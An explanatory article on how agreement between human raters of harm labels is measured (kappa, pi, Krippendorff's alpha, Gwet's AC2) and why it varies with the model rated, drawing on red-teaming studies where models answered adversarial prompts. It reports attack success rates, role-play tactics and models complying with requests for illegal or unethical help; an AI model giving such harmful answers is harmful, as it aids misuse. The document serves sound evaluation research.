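# Why inter-rater reliability of harm labels varies with the model being rated

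## What are harm labels, and how is agreement between raters measured?

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which people who judge the same material separately reach consistent judgements. In AI safety, raters usually judge a model's answers, giving each one a harm label that marks it as harmful or not harmful, or scores how harmful it is. Companies and researchers use these labels to measure how often a model misbehaves when given prompts that invite bad behaviour. They send the model such prompts, have people read the answers, and count those labelled harmful. Raters can disagree, so careful evaluators collect several labels for each answer and publish a measure of how well the labels match.

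The agreement figure depends on the answers being rated as well as on the raters and their instructions. The same panel, using the same prompts and scale, can look reliable on one model's answers and unreliable on another's.

### From prompt to label

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), researchers at the data-labelling company Appen, used a typical procedure in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Twenty-six red teamers (people who attack a model to find its weak points) wrote 726 prompts seeking help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only and half included an image. The researchers sent every prompt to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba, and reset the conversation between prompts. They kept all 2,904 answers, including refusals and partial compliance. They later sent the same prompts to the four successor models and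 collected another 2,904 answers.

Seventeen annotators scored the first batch and twelve the second. They did not know which model had produced an answer or whether its prompt had contained an image, and nobody scored answers to prompts they had written. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), which covers only the first batch, explains that annotators were told to consider each answer's potential real-world impact. Their scale ran from 1, "not at all harmful", through mild, moderate and very harmful to 5, "extremely harmful", which meant severe and perhaps irreversible damage. The first batch received 47,408 ratings, about 16 per answer, and the second received 34,848, exactly 12 per answer.

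Measured agreement also depends on how refusals are scored. A default refusal declines the request without engaging with it, such as "I can't help with that". On the Appen scale it gets a 1, the same score as a full and harmless reply. The annotators also flagged which of their 1s were default refusals, so analysts can separate them afterwards. Ford and colleagues did this when they charted disagreements, giving refusals a level 0. If two raters both score an answer 1 but only one flags it as a refusal, they agree on the original five-point scale but disagree on the six-point scale that includes level 0.

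Real answers do not always fit either scheme. Practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described outputs in which only some fragments met their criteria, and answers that opened with a refusal but then supplied the harmful content. Two raters may label such an answer differently if one stops reading at the refusal and the other continues.

Many evaluations ask only for a two-way label, safe or harmful, or reduce a graded scale to one by choosing a cutoff. They then usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer. For seven of the eight models in the Appen study, the published rate equals the share of ratings above 1, to rounding, so even "mildly harmful" answers counted as successes. Other evaluators use different cutoffs. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many had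 inherited their criterion from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating it. It also compared eight evaluators on identical outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff could change the attack success rate, and in one comparison changed which model looked more robust.

### Observed agreement, and what chance contributes to it

The simplest figure is observed agreement. With two raters it is the share of answers to which both gave the same label. With more than two, some raters will match on an answer and others will not, so the convention is to count pairs. If c raters label an answer, and n₁ of them choose the first category, n₂ the second and so on, agreement on that answer is

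[n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [c(c − 1)]

and observed agreement is the average of this over all answers. Four raters who call an answer safe and one who calls it harmful give (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 0.6.

Everyone understands a percentage. The trouble is that raters can match without having looked at the same thing, or at anything. The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes, makes the point with three invented observers who each say yes or no to 100 cases. Here are observer A's verdicts set against those of B and C:

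| | B says yes | B says no | C says yes | C says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| A says no | 10 | 70 | 0 | 80 |

Rater A agrees with rater B on 80 of 100 cases (10 where both say yes and 70 where both say no). A also agrees with rater C on 80 cases, but C says no every time. If the question were "is this answer harmful?", C could reach 80% agreement with a rater who read every answer without reading any of them.

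The percentage of agreement also depends on the number of categories. Artstein and Poesio (2008) note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people who choose at random, with equal probability, will match half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Raters are therefore more likely to agree by chance on a safe-or-harmful label than on a five-point scale.

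### Correcting for chance

The standard remedy is to ask how much of the available agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number. The best-known coefficients for two raters share this formula and differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

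Cohen's kappa (1960) uses each rater's own habits. If p₁ is the share of answers that the first rater puts in category 1, and q₁ the second rater's share, then

chance agreement (Cohen) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Observers A and B each say yes 20% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.37. Observer C never says yes, so the chance agreement for A and C is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, and kappa is 0. The two pairs have different kappas even though both agree 80% of the time.

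Scott's pi (1955) starts from the labels of both raters together. If m₁ is the share of all labels that fall in category 1, then

chance agreement (Scott) = m₁² + m₂² + …

Fleiss's kappa (1971) extends this to several raters, using the pairwise observed agreement above. The name is confusing because Fleiss generalised Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. If a paper reports only "kappa" for a panel of five, readers can't tell which coefficient was used.

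Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are often close. Artstein and Poesio give an example with 70% observed agreement in which kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341, and they show that pi can never exceed kappa. The two statistics differ in how they define chance agreement. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, recommended kappa when the same two judges rate everyone, noting that it does not assume that judges use the categories equally often. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a defect. They argue that including each rater's idiosyncrasies in the baseline gives two raters a lower kappa for using the categories in the same proportions. Hayes and Krippendorff have the better case if the question is whether a different panel would have produced the same labels, as it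 usually is in a safety evaluation, because the habits of two particular raters are a possible source of error.

Their own candidate is Krippendorff's alpha, which counts disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the average distance between two ratings of the same answer. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pile, whatever answers they belong to. Written out, with n ratings in all, n(a) of which are the score a, and d(a,b) for the distance between scores a and b,

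Dₑ = Σ n(a) × n(b) × d(a,b) / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of scores. Alpha works for any number of raters, and it tolerates gaps. That is handy when people may not score answers to their own prompts, since Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of ratings for every answer. Ford and colleagues report alpha alongside exact agreement and AC2, one of two coefficients (AC1 and AC2) that the statistician Kilem Gwet built on a different idea of chance.

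### Ten answers, worked through

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. The items could be a model's answers, with 1 meaning harmful and 0 meaning safe.

| Answers | Meg's label | Owen's label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | harmful | harmful |
| 9 | harmful | safe |
| 1, 3 and 6 | safe | harmful |
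| 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | safe | safe |

They match on answers 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10, so observed agreement is 0.60.

Meg marks 2 of 10 answers harmful and Owen marks 4. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, so kappa is 0.04 / 0.44, or 0.091. Scott's pi pools both raters' labels. Of the 20 labels, 6 are "harmful", so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and pi is 0.02 / 0.42, or 0.048.

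To compute alpha, we count every mismatch as a distance of 1. Observed disagreement is 4 / 10 = 0.40. There are 14 safe labels and 6 harmful ones, so expected disagreement is (14 × 6 + 6 × 14) / (20 × 19) = 0.442, and alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 0.442, or 0.095. Alpha differs from pi here only because its formula assumes the second label is drawn from the 19 that remain after the first. With thousands of labels, the two would be nearly identical.

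Sixty per cent agreement is therefore only slightly better than chance here. The table also supports the complaint that Cohen's kappa can be lower when raters agree on how common harm is. If Meg and Owen had each marked three answers harmful and still matched on six, chance agreement would have risen to 0.58 and kappa would have fallen by almost half, from 0.091 to 0.048.

Ten answers are far too few for a reliable estimate of alpha. If Owen had marked answer 1 safe, that one label would have raised alpha from 0.095 to 0.24.

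### How far apart are two scores?

When the only labels are safe and harmful, every disagreement counts the same. On a five-point scale, a 1 against a 5 seems like a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 2, and alpha accounts for this through the distance d(a,b). Three choices of d are common.

Nominal distance is 0 when two scores are equal and 1 when they are not, so it suits categories with no order. Interval distance is the squared difference between the scores, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. It treats every step on the scale as the same size, but the step from "mild" to "moderate" may not be as big as the step from "very" to "extremely" harmful.

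Ordinal distance uses only the order of the scores. To get it, count the ratings that lie between the two scores, add half of the ratings at each of the two scores themselves, and square the result. Krippendorff gives an example with 40 ratings, in which the scores 1 to 5 occur 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times. The distances come out like this:

| Scores | Nominal | Interval | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
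| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 11² = 121 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 4² = 16 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 16 | 34² = 1,156 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because a common factor cancels out of alpha. In the last column, the step from 1 to 2 counts more than seven times as much as the step from 4 to 5, because the raters used the low scores more often. Ordinal distance therefore depends partly on the data, so the same two scores can be a different distance apart in another set of answers.

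On these 40 ratings, alpha is 0.743 with nominal distance, 0.815 with ordinal and 0.849 with interval. The gap between nominal and ordinal alpha can be much wider. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers judge how 40 newspaper articles treated a political challenger, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Most disagreements were one step apart, and the same judgements gave a nominal alpha of 0.48 and an ordinal alpha of 0.76.

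Weighted kappa is a version of kappa in which the analyst sets a penalty for each kind of mismatch. In an example from the University of York notes, a health visitor and a family doctor rate the health of 366 people from poor to excellent. Plain kappa is 0.13. Weighted kappa is 0.23 if the penalty is proportional to the number of steps between the two ratings, and 0.35 if it is proportional to the square of that number.

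*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 for ratings of 1,000 attacks on two models. Four people, including the attack's author, rated each attack on a five-point scale for how far it had got an AI assistant to "say something bad". Agreement may have been better than this value suggests, because Fleiss's kappa is a nominal coefficient and treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. If the raters mostly differed by a single step, which the kappa alone cannot show, an ordinal coefficient would have been higher, perhaps much higher.

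### Agreement, reliability and validity

Tinsley and Weiss, writing for counselling psychologists, distinguish agreement from reliability, two terms that people use interchangeably. Agreement is the extent to which judges give exactly the same scores. Reliability, as they define it, is the extent to which the scores keep the same relation to one another from judge to judge, so that a person who ranks high with one judge also ranks high with the others. They measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the ratings that comes from differences among the people rated.

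Their demonstration uses three invented sets of ratings. In each, three judges score ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale.

| Case | Pattern of scores | All three judges within one point | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, spread from 1 to 9 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Same order, but the judges average 3, 5 and 7 | 0 of 10 | 0.18, or 1.00 if differences in level are ignored |
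| 3 | Every score between 3 and 5 | 7 of 10 | −0.10 |

In case 2 the judges never agree on a score, yet they rank the counsellors identically. The equivalent for harm labels is a strict rater and a lenient rater who can both tell which of two answers is worse. This kind of agreement is enough for ranking answers but not for measuring an attack success rate, because the strict rater labels some answers harmful that the lenient rater labels safe.

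In Case 3, the judges' scores are close together for most counsellors, yet the reliability is slightly below zero. Tinsley and Weiss attributed this mainly to the narrow range of the scores, which could have arisen because the counsellors really were similar or because the judges misused the scale. The coefficient does not show which explanation is correct. They advised studying the same people further, or giving the judges a group known to be varied to see whether they can distinguish between its members.

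The distinction between agreement and reliability partly survives for unordered categories. Tinsley and Weiss thought it vanished there because proportional scores make no sense when the labels are not quantities, and they were right about proportionality. But observers A and C matched on 80% of cases even though C's verdicts carried no information about which case was which. Krippendorff lists an inability to distinguish among the units as one of the conditions that make alpha zero. So even with a safe-or-harmful label, observed agreement measures how often raters match, while a chance-corrected coefficient comes closer to measuring whether they can tell one answer from another.

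Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, meaning that the labels are correct. When raters disagree, some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not fit the material, but raters who agree may share a mistake. Harm labels are vulnerable to shared mistakes because harm often depends on facts that the rater cannot check. For example, an answer may give fluent instructions for a dangerous procedure that would not work, and raters without the relevant training could all label it extremely harmful. The human labels in *What Counts as Attack Success?* came from one annotator, whose domain knowledge limited which claims could be checked. Agreement cannot be calculated from one annotator's labels, and a second annotator with the same gaps in knowledge might have agreed closely even where both were wrong.

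A reliability figure is also specific to the material it was measured on. Tinsley and Weiss held that agreement and reliability depend on the subjects as well as on the scale and the judges, and they advised against reusing a figure from a training tape or someone else's study. Hayes and Krippendorff likewise ask that reliability be tested on a random, or nearly random, sample of the data in question. In harm labelling, the material is the models' answers, which change with each new model even when the prompts stay the same.

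## How much does measured reliability differ from one rated model to another?

It can differ a great deal, even when the raters, the prompts and the scale all stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from the Appen red-teaming study. Van Doren and Ford calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the whole first batch of answers, and then separately for each type of prompt and each model:

| Answers included | Alpha | Attack success rate |
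|---|---|---|
| All | 0.799 | 33% |
| To text-only prompts | 0.804 | 35% |
| To prompts with an image | 0.792 | 31% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.818 | 19% |
| Qwen VL Plus (Alibaba) | 0.794 | 39% |
| Pixtral 12B (Mistral) | 0.689 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | 0.534 | 11% |

Alpha differed by 0.284 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, more than twenty times the 0.012 change from adding an image to the prompt.

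The 0.534 would be hard to guess from the overall alpha, which is higher than three of the four per-model values and well above their average of 0.71. The overall alpha can be this high because some models' answers were much more harmful than others'. When raters agree that a typical Pixtral answer differs in harmfulness from a typical Claude answer, that agreement raises the overall alpha, but it doesn't count when alpha is calculated for one model at a time.

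### One panel, four models

Van Doren and Ford set out to compare how safe the models were, but their design also suits a comparison of reliability because every model received the same 726 prompts. Of these, 334 were requests for help with illegal activity, 256 with unethical behaviour and 136 with disinformation. The red teamers' most common tactic was role play, used in 254 prompts. Each of the 363 prompts with an image had a text-only counterpart that used the same tactic.

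The same 17 annotators rated every model's answers blind, and each model received 11,852 ratings. Only the answers differed between models, so a weaker panel, a smaller panel or a more unusual set of prompts can't explain Claude's low alpha.

The annotators differed modestly in strictness, and the harsh raters were on the panel for every rated model. Van Doren and Ford fitted a statistical model that predicted whether a rating would count as a successful attack, allowing for differences between raters and between prompts. The standard deviation in log-odds was 0.66 for raters and 1.92 for prompts. A rater one standard deviation harsher than average had about 1.9 times the usual odds of marking an answer harmful, while a prompt one standard deviation more potent than average multiplied the odds by almost 7.

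Van Doren and Ford thought the low reliability figure for Claude was "likely a result of Claude's higher rate of default refusals". On their account, the annotators did not really disagree about whether Claude's answers were harmless. They based this on a chart of disagreements, in which more than half of those about Claude arose when one annotator flagged a default refusal and another saw a harmless reply. For Pixtral 12B, by contrast, over a fifth of the disagreements were at the harmful end of the scale.

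### Eight models and three measures

The follow-up by Ford and colleagues added the four successor models and the second panel of 12. Their analysis covers 29 participants, the sum of the two panels (17 and 12), so it seems nobody served on both. They had 82,256 ratings across the two phases and published three measures of agreement for each model. The table below lists the models from least to most harmful by the share of ratings above 1, calculated from the published counts.

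| Rated model | Panel | Ratings above 1 | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | first | 10.7% | 64.5% | 0.280 | 0.964 (0.960–0.968) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | second | 19.1% | 70.8% | 0.360 | 0.962 (0.956–0.967) |
| GPT-4o | first | 19.2% | 79.3% | 0.936 | 0.948 (0.939–0.958) |
| GPT-5 | second | 26.6% | 61.7% | 0.276 | 0.928 (0.920–0.936) |
| Qwen Omni | second | 33.9% | 67.1% | 0.912 | 0.866 (0.847–0.884) |
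| Qwen VL Plus | first | 38.6% | 60.4% | 0.862 | 0.840 (0.822–0.858) |
| Pixtral Large | second | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.620 | 0.784 (0.765–0.804) |
| Pixtral 12B | first | 62.4% | 45.7% | 0.691 | 0.773 (0.757–0.788) |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 has the highest AC2 of the eight models and almost the lowest alpha. Pixtral Large has a much higher alpha than Claude (0.620 against 0.280) but a much lower AC2 (0.784 against 0.964). Which of the two models' harm labels appear more reliable therefore depends on the coefficient used.

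AC2 falls at every step down the table as the share of harmful ratings rises, even though the eight models' ratings come from two different panels. This raises doubts about how much AC2 reflects the raters. Its correction for chance agreement is smaller when one score dominates, which favours models whose answers nearly all get a 1.

Alpha is less clearly related to harm. Its rank correlation with the share of harmful ratings is only 0.31, which means very little with eight models. Three of the four least harmful models have the three lowest alphas, but the fourth, GPT-4o, has the highest. Raters scored GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 above 1 almost equally often (19.2% and 19.1% of the time), yet alpha is 0.936 for GPT-4o and 0.360 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a low rate of harmful ratings can't be enough on its own to produce a low alpha. How those ratings are spread over the scale and over the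 answers must also matter.

We also can't use exact agreement to decide which coefficient to believe. Exact agreement was about the same for GPT-5 (62%) and Qwen VL Plus (60%), but alpha was 0.276 for GPT-5 and 0.862 for Qwen VL Plus.

Comparisons between an older model and its successor need more care, because the panel changed as well as the model. Alpha fell from 0.936 for GPT-4o to 0.276 for GPT-5. A worse second panel is unlikely to explain this drop, because alpha rose slightly for Claude and Qwen and fell slightly for Pixtral under the same change of panel. Within the second panel alone, alpha ranged from 0.276 for GPT-5 to 0.912 for Qwen Omni.

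### The same ratings, two sets of alphas

The first-phase models appear in both papers, and their alphas do not match:

| Rated model | Alpha in the 2025 paper | Alpha in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.936 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.534 | 0.280 |

The models keep the same order in both papers, but the gap in alpha between the top and bottom models grows from 0.284 to 0.656. New data can't have caused the change, because both papers describe the same 17 annotators and 47,408 ratings. Ford and colleagues do not explain it. Neither paper states which distance function its alpha uses or whether it counts refusals as a separate level, and either choice could change the result.

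This is a serious gap in the best evidence available. An alpha of 0.534 for Claude suggests mediocre reliability, while one of 0.280 suggests that the labels are nearly useless for telling Claude's answers apart. The safest conclusion is that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the lowest alpha of the four first-phase models under both calculations, though how much lower is much less certain.

In the follow-up, the numbers changed, and Ford and colleagues no longer attribute the low alphas to refusals. GPT-5, which almost never gave a default refusal, has the lowest alpha of all. They argue that the low values arise because some models "evoke inherent ambiguity in human judgements", not because of random noise or careless annotators. They also note that disagreements about the Claude models and GPT-5 were mostly between neighbouring scores, with very few large gaps. In their view, this explains how AC2,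 which gives partial credit for near misses, can be high while alpha is low.

The second part of this account is incomplete, because alpha also gives credit for near misses when it is calculated with an ordinal or interval distance, the expected choice for a five-point scale. The argument holds only if alpha was calculated with a nominal distance, or if something else about these models' ratings lowers it.

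Ford and colleagues found that raters disagreed about the Pixtral models by larger steps, and gave this as the reason for Pixtral's lower reliability. Yet both Pixtral models have a much higher alpha than either Claude model, even though raters disagreed more often and more widely about Pixtral. If an answer is ambiguous when sensible people reach very different verdicts on it, the Pixtral models' answers were more ambiguous than the Claude models'. A low alpha is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers are ambiguous.

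### An earlier result with Gwet's coefficient

In 2023, Meta compared its Llama 2 chat models with several rivals and found a pattern like the one in the AC2 column. Its raters judged answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, including 1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations. Three people scored each answer from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). An answer counted as a violation if at least two of them scored it 1 or 2.

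Meta measured reliability with Gwet's coefficients and got values between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the batch of annotations. The average for the Llama 2 chat models was 0.92 on the AC2 coefficient. Reliability was higher in batches where the models produced few violations, such as those for Llama 2, Falcon and ChatGPT, than in batches where violations were common, such as those for Vicuna.

Unlike Appen's scale, Meta's five-point scale used points 3 to 5 to separate safe answers by helpfulness. Falcon's short answers were usually safe but often earned only a 3. Meta's reliability figures therefore partly reflect agreement about helpfulness, not just harm. Meta also described reliability by batch and did not give a coefficient for every model.

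Even so, two evaluations with different raters, prompts and scales found that Gwet's coefficient was higher for safer models. The direction of the effect depends on the coefficient, at least for models like these. Someone who had read only Meta's results would conclude that people agree most about safe models, while the alphas for Claude and GPT-5 alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

### Other panels

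Few other studies break human agreement down by the model being rated. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Six licensed clinicians at Spring Health, a mental-health company, read 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, many of whom were at some risk of suicide. There were 30 conversations each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation, without knowing which chatbot it came from, on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it directed the user to human help.

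Alpha was 0.77 overall, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82. The clinicians were most consistent about GPT-4o, but the intervals for the three chatbots overlapped. Because the clinicians finished one chatbot before starting the next, the running totals give a rough idea of how much reliability differed between chatbots. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90. The interval around the first value ran from 0.71 to 0.89, so a study of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.1 between chatbots. It would have had a better chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o and Claude in the first Appen paper.

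Bentley and colleagues looked at each chatbot separately because, in practice sessions, the clinicians had been less consistent about chatbots that gave longer answers with more parts. Such answers would be harder to judge, since two readers have more chances to give weight to different passages. The Appen studies can't rule out that their raters also found some models' answers harder to score, apart from the effect of the formulas when most ratings are the same.

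Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that how reliably a model can be rated depends on the criterion. In *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers*, three raters scored three chatbots' answers to 24 questions, and reliability was measured with the intraclass correlation. None of the criteria was harm. For scientific accuracy, the correlation was 1.000 for both Gemini and ChatGPT and 0.631 for DeepSeek. For how understandable the answers were, it was only 0.446 for Gemini, compared with 0.947 for ChatGPT. DeepSeek had the highest correlation for respectful language about autism, at 0.912, compared with 0.635 for Gemini.

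The study attributes the two perfect reliability scores to a ceiling effect, in which all three raters gave identical ratings on all 24 questions. If every rating was the maximum, the ratings did not vary and the intraclass correlation is undefined, because it is a proportion of the total variance, which is zero. The reported 1.000 would then be a convention and would not show that the raters could tell a good answer from a bad one.

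### Why there is so little evidence

Many evaluations have the labels to compare reliability between models but publish one coefficient for all of them. In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators labelled 3,000 answers from a range of models as safe or unsafe. They were unanimous on 92% of the answers, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.83. The models differed widely in style and safety, and some answers were incoherent or just repeated the prompt. Agreement might vary from model to model under these conditions, but we can't tell from a single kappa whether it did.

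*Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* has the same limitation. Raters judged 265 answers, 53 from each of five chatbots, and Fleiss's kappa for safety was 0.893. The share of safe answers, which might affect kappa, ranged from 62.3% for DeepSeek to 90.6% for Gemini.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers seven models but reports agreement for each pair of raters (two humans and an automated judge), not for each model. Its harmful rates range from 1.5% to 3.1% among four Qwen and Llama models, and it notes that the imbalance of labels makes kappa lower than raw agreement. One human marked 161 answers harmful and the other marked 103. The pairwise figures help identify an unusual rater, but they cannot show whether the two humans disagreed more often over one model than another.

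Sometimes the way labels were collected makes it impossible to compare reliability across models. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of graduate students judge answers to 984 prompts from three small models, Mistral 7B, MPT 7B and StableLM 7B. The two students in each pair submitted one consensus judgement per answer, so there are no separate labels to check against each other.

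As a substitute, two of the researchers rated the answers to five prompts from each pair, 85 in all, and compared their results with the students'. The rank-biased overlap, which measures how closely two rankings match on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66. This figure can't be broken down by model either, because the students had marked harmless answers 0 and ranked the harmful ones against each other, so each comparison involved all three models at once. Atil and colleagues rejected Krippendorff's alpha for the same reason, since a 1 could mean either the least harmful of three harmful answers or the only harmful one.

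The evidence is thin because the detailed per-model figures for human harm labels come from one company, one set of 726 English prompts and eight models, half of which have two conflicting alphas. Meta's figures support the pattern for Gwet's coefficient but come in batches, and the clinicians' study has too few conversations per chatbot to distinguish between them. Small samples will often be a problem even where researchers have kept separate labels. In the lung cancer study, for example, a kappa for Gemini alone would depend on five unsafe answers.

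## Why do the same raters score lower when nearly every answer is safe?

A chance-corrected coefficient compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree if they assigned the same labels at random. When nearly every answer is safe, random labelling also produces very little disagreement, so a few mistakes can make raters look hardly better than chance, even if they are working as carefully as before.

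The prevalence of a trait is the share of cases that have it. For harm labels, this is the harmful rate, the share of a model's answers that are truly harmful. The prevalence effect is the change in a coefficient when the harmful rate changes but the raters' error rates stay the same.

### Two raters whose accuracy never changes

A rater's sensitivity (Se) is the chance of marking a truly harmful answer harmful, and specificity (Sp) is the chance of marking a truly safe answer safe. Suppose two raters have the same sensitivity and specificity, and that they err independently given the truth, so that once we know whether an answer is harmful, one rater's mistake makes the other's no more or less likely. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, compared coefficients under these assumptions, and the University of York notes use a simpler version with a single accuracy rate.

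If p is the harmful rate, each rater marks a share P of the answers harmful:

P = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the harm that the rater catches and the second is false alarms on safe answers.

On a truly harmful answer, the raters disagree if one catches the harm and the other misses it, which has probability 2Se(1 − Se). On a safe answer the probability is 2Sp(1 − Sp). Overall, then,

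observed disagreement = 2[p·Se(1 − Se) + (1 − p)·Sp(1 − Sp)]

Two people who label at random, each using "harmful" a share P of the time, disagree with probability 2P(1 − P). Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement:

kappa = 1 − [p·Se(1 − Se) + (1 − p)·Sp(1 − Sp)] / [P(1 − P)]

If we score a harmful label as 1 and a safe label as 0, P(1 − P) is the variance of the labels. Part of that variance comes from raters' mistakes within the harmful answers and within the safe ones, and this part is the square bracket in the numerator. The rest comes from the difference between harmful and safe answers, and equals p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)². Subtracting the mistakes from the total leaves

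kappa = p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [P(1 − P)]

Under these assumptions, kappa is the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences in harmfulness. Both raters use "harmful" equally often, so Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are equal. With many answers, Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same.

Take two careful raters with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The formulas give:

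| Harmful rate | Share each rater marks harmful | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 2% | 4.7% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

Observed agreement rises down the table while kappa falls sharply. As the harmful rate drops from 50% to 2%, the raters' disagreement halves, from 12% of answers to 6%, but the disagreement expected by chance falls much faster, from 50% to 9%. On the verbal scale in the York notes, adapted from Landis and Koch (1977), the same two raters' agreement is "good" at a harmful rate of 50%, "fair" at 2% and "poor" at 0.5%.

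It helps to count answers. Out of 1,000 answers at a harmful rate of 2%, 20 are harmful and 980 are safe. Each rater catches 18 of the 20 on average and wrongly flags about 29 of the 980, so most of the 47 harmful labels are false alarms. The two raters' false alarms mostly land on different answers. When one rater marks an answer harmful, the other confirms it only 36% of the time, compared with 87% when half the answers are harmful. If the labels are there to pick out which answers are harmful, kappa is picking up a real problem. (Whether a reliability coefficient should behave this way is a separate argument.)

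### False alarms do most of the damage

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p(1 − p), and writing J for Se + Sp − 1, gives a more revealing version:

kappa = J² / [J² + Se(1 − Se)/(1 − p) + Sp(1 − Sp)/p]

The last term in the denominator is the noise from false alarms divided by the harmful rate. For the two raters above, it rises from 0.06 when half the answers are harmful to 5.8 when 0.5% are, while J² stays at 0.76 and the term for missed harm barely changes.

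When few answers are harmful, kappa depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. At a harmful rate of 2%, raising the raters' sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99 would lift kappa only from 0.33 to 0.39, while raising their specificity from 0.97 to 0.99 would lift it to 0.57. If they never raised a false alarm, kappa would be 0.90 at this rate and 0.82 if half the answers were harmful, so rare harm lowers kappa only when false alarms are common relative to the harm.

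Kappa would also be low for a model that complied with nearly every harmful request. Gwet set sensitivity and specificity at 0.9 for both raters, which fixes observed agreement at 0.82 whatever the harmful rate. Kappa was 0.64 when 50% of answers were harmful, 0.39 at 10%, 0.25 at 5% and 0.07 at 1%. The values at 90%, 95% and 99% were the same as those at 10%, 5% and 1%. Kappa peaks at 50% only because Gwet's raters are equally accurate on harmful and safe answers. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the peak moves to a harmful rate of about 36%.

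A reliability check on a sample with extra cases from the rare category gives a higher kappa than the population would, as explained in the University of York notes. An evaluator who tests the two raters on a set where half the answers are harmful gets a kappa of 0.76, but the kappa for a model with a 2% harmful rate is 0.33. In *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, Thompson and Walter (1988) described kappa's dependence on prevalence as strong and advised running reliability studies in populations similar to those where people will use the measure.

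### When some answers are harder than others

The formula assumes that every safe answer is equally likely to be mislabeled as harmful and that every harmful one is equally easy to recognize. But some real answers are clear-cut and others are borderline, so two raters will tend to mislabel the same ones.

*Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* (Uebersax, 1987) gives an example about diagnosis. If clinicians each detect 70% of positive cases and err independently, the chance that two of them both detect a positive case is 49%. If half the positive cases are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, each clinician still detects 70% on average, but the chance that both detect a positive case rises to 53%.

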